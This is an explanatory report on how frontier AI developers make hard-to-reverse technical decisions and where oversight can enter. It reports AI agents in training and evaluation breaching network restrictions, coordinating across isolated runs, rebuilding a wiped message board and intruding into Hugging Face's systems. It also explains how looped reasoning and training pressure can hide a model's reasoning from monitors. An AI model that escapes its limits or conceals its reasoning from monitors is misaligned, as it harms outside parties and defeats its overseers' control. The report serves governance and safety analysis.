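# How AI developers make irreversible technical decisions without board, government or public review

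## How a frontier model is built and where review can enter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a single program that writes text and software, answers scientific questions and, increasingly, operates other software for a user. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. Building one requires a long series of technical decisions, from how many chips to order to which behaviour to reward, and company staff make many of them before anyone outside knows the model exists. Boards of directors, governments and the public each have ways of reviewing what companies do. This report examines how far that review extends to technical decisions, especially those that are difficult or impossible to undo.

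### Basic terms

A model has an architecture and weights. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output, and the weights are the billions of numbers those calculations use. Computers set the weights through training, in which they pass examples through the model, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A training run is this process from start to finish, usually on a large cluster of chips.

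Engineers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run. If hardware fails or the training goes wrong, they go back to the last good checkpoint. They can also test a checkpoint to see what the partly trained model can do, which lets a reviewer examine it before the run ends. Going back to a checkpoint undoes only the training that came after it, leaving the architecture and the effects of earlier training data unchanged.

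The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The planners choose the number of weights and tokens, so they know the approximate total before the run begins, which makes FLOP a convenient way for laws to pick out large models.

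### From research plan to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages that run from data collection to monitoring after release, and notes that they often overlap. To see who decides what, it helps to begin earlier, with the contract for computing capacity, and to treat reinforcement learning and use inside the company as stages of their own. Companies publish little about who approves what before release. A typical division of labour, which no single company need follow exactly, looks like this:

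| Stage | Decision | Who usually takes it | Who could in principle review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute contract | How much capacity, where, for how long | Chief executive, with finance and infrastructure heads | Board; planning and energy authorities |
| Architecture and data | How the model computes; what it learns from | Chief scientist and research leads | Staff safety group; board; outside experts under confidentiality |
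| Small-scale experiments | Which designs to try, which to enlarge | Research teams | Research managers; staff safety group |
| Pre-training run | Size, start date, conditions for stopping | Senior research leaders and chief executive | Staff safety group; board; a regulator with advance notice |
| RL run | Tasks, rewards, tools the model may use | Training leads; top management for the largest runs | Staff safety and security groups; board; a regulator with access |
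| Use inside the company | Which staff and systems get the model, with what permissions | Senior management | Staff safety group; board; a regulator that receives internal reports |
| Release | Whether, when, to whom, with which safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate | Staff safety group; board; regulator; outside testers; press and public |

A developer has to secure chips well before it has settled every detail of the model it will train on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some developers own these chips and others rent them. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI built Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on its largest training run so far, using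 more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most developers use) at its Stargate site in Texas. A contract on that scale reveals a good deal about a company's plans. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argued that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, because it would be too big to serve users efficiently. Demand for finished models has grown since then, which may have weakened the claim. The public can sometimes see the power plant beside a cluster in satellite images, but cannot see the model. A board that approves such a cluster as capital spending has probably approved a very large training run in outline, even if nobody described the decision that way.

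Developers choose the model's architecture next, or at the same time. Most leading models are transformers, a design that lets the model weigh which parts of its input matter most, but developers modify it, and some changes affect more than cost. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), published the week Astra was released, describes a technique in part of the model that leaves some of its reasoning outside readable text. Several safety experts objected, and OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. This public argument began when the model was ready for release.

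Data choices draw less attention but may matter as much. Developers can choose whether to filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI credits improvements in the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during later training. Careless data choices can presumably also make a model less safe. Researchers settle most of the data's composition before the large training run starts.

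Developers choose a model's design mainly by experiment. Research teams train small models with competing designs and use scaling laws, which are observed regularities between a model's size, data, compute and performance, to estimate how each design would perform at full size. A large laboratory can run many such experiments at once, and it would make little sense for a board to review each one. The decision that deserves attention is the choice of one design for the large run, which a research organisation can make in an ordinary meeting.

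Most of the material for an early review exists before pre-training begins. Belfield lists what a company could share at that point: the expected start and end dates, the expected FLOP, a description of the data, the location of the cluster, the expected level of capability, and the groups that will test the model. He argues that companies already have this information, so sharing it would take little effort, though they may regard dates and FLOP as commercial secrets. Sixteen companies also promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate. However, much of the information is forecast, and Belfield grants that scaling laws are not an exact science and that capabilities can surprise developers in the middle of a run. A reviewer at this stage therefore has the most options and the least evidence about the actual model. Until shortly before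 Belfield wrote, governments first heard of a powerful new model when the company announced it.

Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it, and an important part of this work is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks and penalises it for failing. Many of these tasks now involve running code or using other tools, so a model can do damage while it is still in training or testing. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour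 and the safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A company can therefore start, stop and restart an RL run separately, long after it has chosen the architecture. Neither post identifies the person or body that made these decisions.

A company's own staff usually get a working model first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to appear there first, and found that governance of this stage "appears absent". In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Kwon and Casper describe new laws in California and New York that explicitly cover internal use but leave important terms undefined. Internal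 versions often have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, in some cases including the ability to change experimental code or launch training runs. A model with such permissions can help to build its successor. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company's models.

Release involves the most reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, staff run evaluations before deployment, compare the results with defined risk tiers, and document why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal staff body, makes recommendations. The same process can clear a model for continued development and internal use, but the framework covers models that OpenAI has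 deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". Material changes to the framework itself go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. After release, customers, journalists and independent researchers can test the model.

### Technical commitments

Several of these decisions are technical commitments, meaning that they concern whether or how to build a model and they narrow later choices. Job titles and budgets do not show which decisions have this effect. One example is ordering a cluster suited to one kind of training. Another is starting a pre-training run on a particular architecture, because every later stage works with the weights from that run.

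A product decision concerns how people get and use an existing model, such as its price, its name, which customers get it first, and which content filter is applied to it. The company can change most of these without retraining. Some product decisions are still irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, but that decision is about distribution, and outsiders can see it at once. The distinction between technical and product decisions roughly follows one in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), where development means designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards to a system, and deployment means releasing it to users or applying it to real tasks.

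Most research choices are easy to reverse. A team that tries an unusual setting in a small model can drop it after a few days and lose only that much computing time. The same setting becomes a commitment when a months-long training run uses it and other teams start to build their tools around it. There is no sharp line between an experiment and a commitment. The difference depends on what the company would have to redo if it changed its mind, not on the technique alone.

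### Three senses of "bypass"

Critics often complain that AI companies bypass oversight. The word covers three different situations, and only one of them involves breaking a rule.

In the first case, somebody evades an existing review rule. Suppose a company requires its staff safety group to review every training run above a certain number of FLOP. A manager in a hurry splits one planned run into two, each just under the limit, and combines the results afterwards.

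In the second case, a research director adopts an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Nobody else reviews the choice, because no law, board resolution or company policy requires it. The director has done nothing improper and may have thought about the decision with great care.

In the third case, the review happens too late to change the training data. The safety group examines a finished model four weeks before its announced launch and traces a serious flaw to that data. A proper repair would mean repeating a three-month training run. The group can ask for an extra filter, a smaller launch or a delay, and may well get one of these, but nobody will seriously consider changing the data and retraining the model.

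Evasion, missing rules and late review need different remedies. To counter evasion, a company or regulator needs records that outsiders can check, protection for employees who report what they saw, and penalties. These measures don't help where there is no rule to enforce. Someone first has to decide whether the choice warrants a rule, and many research choices won't. When review comes too late, the same people can ask the same questions, but they have to ask them before the training run starts or at a checkpoint, and someone has to give them the information by then. A reformer who mistakes late review for evasion will probably add penalties without moving the review earlier.

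### Where formal review sits today

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. As of December 2025, nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. These figures count what companies wrote down, which is weaker evidence than a record of training runs they stopped.

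In most of the policies, a dangerous capability triggers such a condition, and staff detect it by testing a model. OpenAI's policy, in the passages that METR quotes, requires robust safeguards before deployment once a model reaches a "High" level of capability, and safeguards during development as well once it reaches "Critical". Staff can run those tests only once they have at least a checkpoint. By then the company has signed the compute contract, fixed the architecture and spent much of the pre-training budget. Such a rule can stop the rest of the current run or the next one, but it doesn't give anyone a say over the design.

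The law has focused even more on release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation, in which a product is developed before customers use it and duties begin when it enters the market. They contrast it with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before they test a drug. AI models are reviewed at release partly because that is when the public is exposed to them, and partly because a finished model gives testers far better evidence than a plan does. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and a reviewer who waits until a model is finished has the fewest options left. With some exceptions, companies and legislators have tied formal review to release, the last decision in the process.

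## What makes a technical decision hard to reverse

Late review does little harm if the company can still easily reverse the decision, and often it can. But a developer cannot take back a model it has published, and it may owe a supplier for chips it no longer wants. Replacing a design can take months. A company that speeds up and later slows down cannot make its competitors slow down too. People call all of these decisions "irreversible", although the obstacles to reversing them have little in common.

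In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Once the need is plain, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains that he measured this difficulty by "control cost", the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. He studied projects including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and linked high control costs to long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. A cluster of 100,000 chips with its own power supply has all of these features.

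Politics can also make a technical decision hard to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how people and institutions adjust to a technology until groups with an interest in its survival obstruct effective control. Some later writers find Collingridge's contrast between an early and a late stage too simple and, according to Genus and Stirling, prefer to assess a technology "mid-stream", while it is still taking shape. AI training suits that approach unusually well because reviewers can test checkpoints.

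### Publication, theft and harm during training

Some outcomes are strictly irreversible, meaning that no amount of money can restore the earlier state. The most extreme case is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights. People can then copy the file to their own computers and run it without contacting the developer. They can also train the model further, which can remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a dangerous ability, it can delete the file from its own site and publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old version can keep using it.

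A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can add a filter, drop a customer or switch the model off the same day. These steps don't undo harm that users have already done, but they limit further harm. The developer can also still publish the weights later, whereas one that has published them can no longer withhold them. Open release has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model and sparing users from depending on one supplier. Those benefits may well justify a release, but any review has to finish before it.

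If a model's weights are stolen, they end up outside the developer's control, just as if the developer had published them. Managers make the decision that matters earlier, when they settle how well to protect the weights and how many people and systems can access them during training. That decision looks like routine security administration. After a theft, the company can fix the weakness in its security, but it can't retrieve the stolen copy.

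A model can also cause lasting harm while it is still in training or testing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises what a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found about one example, the Hugging Face break-in. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to stay separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

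Restoring an older checkpoint would not have helped Hugging Face, whose staff had to deal with the intrusion. Data that an intruder has copied can't be recalled, and neither can a published model. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people can control irreversible decisions only if somebody can prevent or constrain them beforehand. For training, that means reviewing what the model can reach before training starts, since two months passed between the first warning and a proper understanding of that warning.

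### Compute and power contracts

A company can get out of a contract at a price, which the contract usually states. Anthropic's contracts are now the clearest examples of such terms, because the company filed a prospectus for a stock-market listing with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026.

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ widely. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which appeared before the public filing, for an estimate of up to $517 billion for the eleven months to August 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters worked from a confidential draft of the prospectus and reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s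 $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest total, $900.9 billion, from an amendment of 10 November that covers purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Totals vary greatly depending on whether they include leases, so the difference between $517 billion and $900.9 billion does not measure a few months' new spending. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases in the October filing, and as much as $750 billion when he included deals to lease chips.

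How hard a computing contract is to reverse depends more on its exit terms than on its total value. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum that Anthropic owes its three largest cloud suppliers. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) sets out Anthropic's terms with SpaceX, a rocket company that also rents out data centres. *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, separates out commitments that may never take full effect.

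| Commitment | Amount | Way out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Mostly none, short of a serious breach left uncorrected; payment due even for unused capacity | Sean; Infobae |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | As for Google | Sean; Infobae |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | As for Google | Sean; Infobae |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 | Infobae |
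| Conditional or terminable arrangements | $213.8 billion | Depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights | Cape Fear Advisors |

These rows may overlap and don't add up to the full $900.9 billion, but they show that "commitment" covers both debts Anthropic can hardly escape and a contract it could leave by mid-2027.

Contracts can also become harder to leave over time. When SpaceX first disclosed its deal in May 2026, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October the monthly payment at full delivery had risen to about $3.1 billion. The earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). Musk wrote that SpaceX,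 not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. A mutual exit clause lets the developer change its mind, but it also lets the supplier leave, in this case possibly before the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's has arrived.

Anthropic has also promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, IBTimes UK reports. It is arranging for partners to supply land, power and buildings, where it will lease computing capacity. Payments on these leases come to $125.2 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A grid connection keeps much of its value if the developer drops a particular model, because other work or other tenants can use the power.

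The same holds for the chips. None of these contracts obliges Anthropic to start a given training run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company treats its computing capacity as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool among training, research and customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill on serving customers. If it halted a run, it could use at least some of the freed capacity to serve customers, whose demand it says exceeds supply. If it left the SpaceX capacity idle for two weeks, it would waste about $1.4 billion at the full monthly rate.

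Anthropic's compute contracts do create a need for revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Kahn points out that customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations. A company in that position can still cancel a training run, but it will find it harder to do without the better model that the run was supposed to produce.

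Collingridge described a similar pattern among electricity planners, which he called the "hedging circle". Planners feared a shortage more than a surplus, so they assumed demand would grow strongly and built for it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand grew, and the forecast appeared correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that too little capacity would send customers to competitors and too much could leave the company unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that he also said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts. That is more cautious than Collingridge's planners were, but once the company has bought the capacity, it has the same reason to create demand for it.

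OpenAI's contracts are harder to examine because its only filing for a stock market listing so far is confidential. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and OpenAI listed no exit terms with either, so they are better evidence of what it plans to spend than of what it owes.

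Reporters covering Anthropic's filing have focused on prices and notice periods. They have not established whether directors voted on each contract, or heard outside technical advice before voting. American law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign a registration statement of this kind, so Anthropic's directors have at least signed a description of the contracts, though only after the company had entered into most of them.

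### How a design becomes expensive to replace

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out why a technology can become hard to dislodge even if it isn't the best available. In his model, first published in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. There are two types of buyer, one that initially prefers A and one that initially prefers B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from its use and improve it. A buyer's payoff from either technology is a starting value plus a fixed gain for each earlier adopter of that technology.

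In an invented example, buyers choose in turn between technologies A and B, and each buyer is equally likely to prefer either. Buyers value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 5, plus 1 for each earlier adopter. At first everyone takes their favourite, and the lead moves up and down at random. Once A happens to get six adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, because A's lead adds 6 to its value and their preference for B is worth only 5. Every later buyer then chooses A too. With these numbers, one technology captures the market after 36 choices on average, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

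A small subsidy could have changed which technology won while the two were close. Once A leads by 20 adopters, a buyer who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 15 to choose it, and each further adopter of A raises that amount. Arthur treats this loss of flexibility as separate from inefficiency, because the winner may or may not be the worse technology. Small incentives keep working where returns diminish with use, as when each new hydroelectric dam has to go on a poorer site.

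Arthur thought a technology most often becomes hard to replace when people adopt it for good reasons and, by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. His best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists learned it, teachers taught it and other manufacturers copied it, so the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

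A technical decision becomes harder to reverse as an AI company builds on it. Engineers write software to run one architecture efficiently, evaluators build tests around how it behaves, and researchers collect small tricks that work on it. Each addition makes the next project easier to do on that architecture, so switching to another becomes relatively harder. If the architecture also makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow, that drawback becomes more difficult to remove as this work accumulates.

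Arthur's model fits the industry better than it fits a single company. His buyers decide separately, and none of them considers what the others lose. A company's managers can add up the whole cost of switching and order everyone to switch together. Across the industry, many companies share chip suppliers, programming tools and a pool of trained staff, but none of them can order the rest to switch. Arthur also found that two technologies can coexist if the gains from experience level off.

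FindLaw's reference entry on path dependence uses a stricter test, reserving "lock-in" for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching costs are not high. By that standard, a company that keeps a good architecture because replacing it would take six months is being sensible. That is a fair objection to inferring from high switching costs that a company has chosen badly. But a reviewer has reason to care about switching costs even when the design is the best one known, because someone may later find a safety defect.

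Companies can make a technical decision easier to reverse by maintaining an alternative. UA.News reports that Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on one supplier. A research group could likewise keep a small team working on a second architecture. Arthur suggested a public version, in which a central authority pays to explore promising but unpopular paths. Maintaining alternatives costs money every year and will look wasteful most of the time.

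### Rivals that do not reverse

A company may be able to undo everything it has done internally and still not restore the earlier situation. Suppose it announces a much larger training run, and a competitor responds by starting its own run sooner than planned. The first company then finds a safety problem and cancels. By then the competitor has hired people and signed contracts, and it has no reason to cancel too.

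The central argument of Rosenbacke and colleagues is that each company can slow only its own pace, so a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, notes that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A laboratory that is sure its competitors will press on has a motive to do so first, before any of them has acted. Collingridge thought that competition also narrows the options under consideration, because firms race to improve the same design and stop looking at others.

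Most of the evidence for this competitive pressure comes from the companies under it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. On his reading, the company also claims it will lose to rivals unless its AI systems come to improve their own successors. Executives may sincerely believe this, but it is also convenient to tell investors and to give as a reason for not stopping.

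OpenAI's two-week pause is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since the company still released its flagship model soon afterwards. The evidence is weak, though, because a company that stopped for a year might well fare differently. Competitive lock-in is the one obstacle that an agreement could remove with little direct loss, provided each side could check that the others were complying. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

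### The value of waiting

Two economics papers showed that being able to decide later, with better information, has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects that permanently destroy a natural environment, and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict them to some degree. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages leave out option value and will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no particular aversion to risk.

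For example, a company might be considering a training run on a new design. There is a 0.6 probability that the design turns out well and the company gains 100, and a 0.4 probability that it turns out badly and the company loses 120, none of which it can recover. Committing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, so a planner who looks only at the average will go ahead.

The company could instead spend 10 on tests and a delay that would reveal which kind of design it has. It would then commit only if the results were good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, which is 38 more than committing immediately. Waiting is better as long as the tests and delay cost less than 48, the expected loss they avoid (0.4 × 120).

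If the company could back out of a bad commitment for a loss of 25, committing now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 25 = 50, the same as waiting. If the loss is smaller than 25, the company should commit now and correct its mistakes as it finds them.

In general, it is better to wait as long as the loss from delay is smaller than the probability of failure times the loss from failure. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached much the same condition for business investment: a firm should commit only when it would lose more by deferring than the information is worth. The prize of 100 doesn't affect the comparison, because if the design is good, the company collects it whether or not it waits. Someone who argues for haste because a new model would bring enormous benefits therefore has to show that a delay would lose those benefits, which is harder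 than showing that they are large.

Waiting is still the better choice if the tests catch more than about 21% of the bad designs and never reject a good one. In practice, tests also reject some good designs, which would raise the threshold.

Review should therefore be stricter the harder a decision is to reverse and the more likely it is that someone will need to reverse it. A team that can abandon a small experiment within a day needs nobody's consent. A reviewer should see the plan for a pre-training run before it begins and look again at checkpoints, because a flaw in the design can waste months. Publishing the weights of a highly capable model should get the strictest review, and that review should happen before release. A board reviewing a compute contract should examine the notice period and the payments for unused capacity as well as the price, because those terms determine how much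 freedom the company keeps.

### Whether a training run can be undone

Starting a frontier training run is literally reversible, although people sometimes say it isn't. Staff can stop a run in minutes, and OpenAI stopped and later restarted large runs in 2026. If engineers discover in week ten that data added in week four damaged the model, they can go back to the checkpoint from week three, losing seven weeks of training.

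Returning to an earlier checkpoint can't fix a fault in the architecture or in data used from the first day of training. The company can still start again, but it will pay most of the original cost and lose the time. The decision to start a training run therefore becomes more expensive to reverse each week, but it remains reversible, unlike publication.

Past spending can make a poor design hard to abandon even when a manager correctly ignores it and considers only future costs and benefits. Suppose a training run with a flawed design would cost $2 billion and produce a model worth $1.5 billion, while a better design would cost the same and produce a model worth $2.2 billion. At the start the choice is easy, since the flawed run would lose $500 million and the better one would earn $200 million.

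Suppose the company discovers the flaw halfway through. Finishing costs another $1 billion and yields $1.5 billion, a gain of $500 million. Starting again still earns only $200 million, so a manager who ignores sunk costs will finish the flawed model. If the flaw also exposes outsiders to an expected harm of $400 million, finishing is worth only $100 million to society, and starting again is the better choice. But the company does not bear that harm unless the law or its own rules make it do so. Management therefore has good commercial reasons to continue, and a reviewer who arrives halfway through will find no error in its reasoning to correct.

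The most serious objection is that delay causes irreversible losses too. If a better model would have sped up a medical discovery, some patients will not live to benefit from a later one. A company that waits may lose customers for good, or a less careful competitor may set the terms for everyone else. In the option-value argument, these losses are part of the cost of delay, and when that cost exceeds 48 in the example, the company should commit at once. Economists have also found conditions under which the preference for flexibility fails altogether. One, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, is a low willingness to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

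The argument for delay also depends on somebody learning something in the meantime. If the company in the example waits, runs no tests and then commits anyway, it has spent 10 to take the same gamble, which is now worth 2 instead of 12. For some hazards, the only informative test is to train a model and observe it, so a complete halt produces little evidence. A smaller training run can produce some evidence, and OpenAI used the time this way while its largest run was on hold.

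## Choosing architectures and training methods that affect human oversight

Reviewers waiting for better evidence can get some of the best from the text a current model writes to itself while it works on a problem. Some design decisions make this text shorter, less informative or unnecessary, so a developer that makes one of these decisions also limits what every later reviewer can learn.

### Reasoning in text and reasoning in numbers

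A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action such as running a program. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and the model uses it as working memory. To produce each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, each of which performs one round of calculation. It then adds the token to its input and starts again at the first layer. A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 consecutive rounds before it produces a token, so a calculation that needs 5,000 has to pass through the text dozens of times. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought for sufficiently difficult tasks. People can understand the chain of thought by default, because models learn to use words much as humans do.

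A developer can loosen this restriction by sending the numbers from a later layer straight back to an earlier one, so that the model does more rounds of calculation without writing a token. This technique is called "recurrent depth" or a "looped transformer". If a model did nearly all its reasoning this way, it would reason in internal numerical states that people cannot read, which researchers have nicknamed "neuralese".

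A model's internal state can carry far more information than a token of text. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 holds at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. An internal state of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, nearly ten thousand times as much. A model may use only a small part of that capacity, but if it reasons in its internal state, it no longer has to reduce each intermediate result to a token.

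Looping also saves money. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers that runs them twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers. It does about as much arithmetic per token as the larger model, but it needs less memory because it stores half as many layers. It may also write fewer tokens, which would save computing time.

Written reasoning makes models easier to supervise, though developers did not adopt it for that purpose. *What is neuralese?*, an online explainer, calls this safety benefit accidental. The benefit is considerable because a person or another model can read the text and look for signs of bad intentions. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. They also describe researchers who found faulty tests by reading the reasoning, for instance when a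 model had noticed it was being tested. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can still fail, because the text is an incomplete record of the model's computation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning and tasks for which it only tends to. If a dangerous task is too hard to do without writing, the relevant reasoning has to appear somewhere in the text, although it may look harmless. If the model could do the task without writing, the absence of suspicious text is weak evidence that it behaved well.

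### How training can distort the written reasoning

A developer can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its plans without changing the standard transformer design. In much of today's reinforcement learning, a program checks only the final result, such as whether software the model wrote works. Making the reasoning look respectable earns no extra reward, so the text can reveal a plan that would never appear in the model's answer.

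That changes if the developer also rewards the reasoning text. A penalty for suspicious sentences may teach the model to stop planning misconduct, or only to stop writing about it, and the score improves either way. Even a reward for brevity can teach the model to leave out important steps. But rewarding the reasoning might also teach a model to reason more safely and let developers supervise work whose results are hard to check. Korbak and colleagues therefore wanted more research on the trade-off rather than an outright ban.

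Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers can make its reasoning more agreeable too. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Engineers may also read the reasoning to find tasks on which models cheat, repair those tasks, and train again. Even if they never reward the text directly, over several training runs they may favour models whose cheating doesn't show in it. If developers reward a model only for correct results, its language may also drift away from readable English, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the text makes sense.

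A developer can therefore apply this pressure by accident. An engineer might pass a model's whole transcript to a grading program that was supposed to see only the answer. The scores would look normal, and colleagues might discover the mistake only after months of training. They could fix the program in minutes, but the model's weights would already reflect the faulty rewards.

OpenAI's Astra is a less clear-cut example of an unintended effect. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, and that OpenAI says it did not aim for this. This suggests that the company changed something important for supervision without deciding to, though it doesn't show that anyone rewarded the reasoning text by mistake.

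OpenAI researchers later investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). They found that better pre-training and some architectural changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training data produced by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The paper appeared on 10 November, more than two months after Astra's release.

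An earlier study had pointed the other way on reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities found that one common form of it reduced a model's control over its reasoning by more than a factor of ten, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The studies used different models and training set-ups, so both results may be correct. But a developer that had relied on the first result to approve its training method would have been falsely reassured a few months later. Developers need to repeat the measurement on checkpoints of each new model.

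### What researchers asked of developers in 2025

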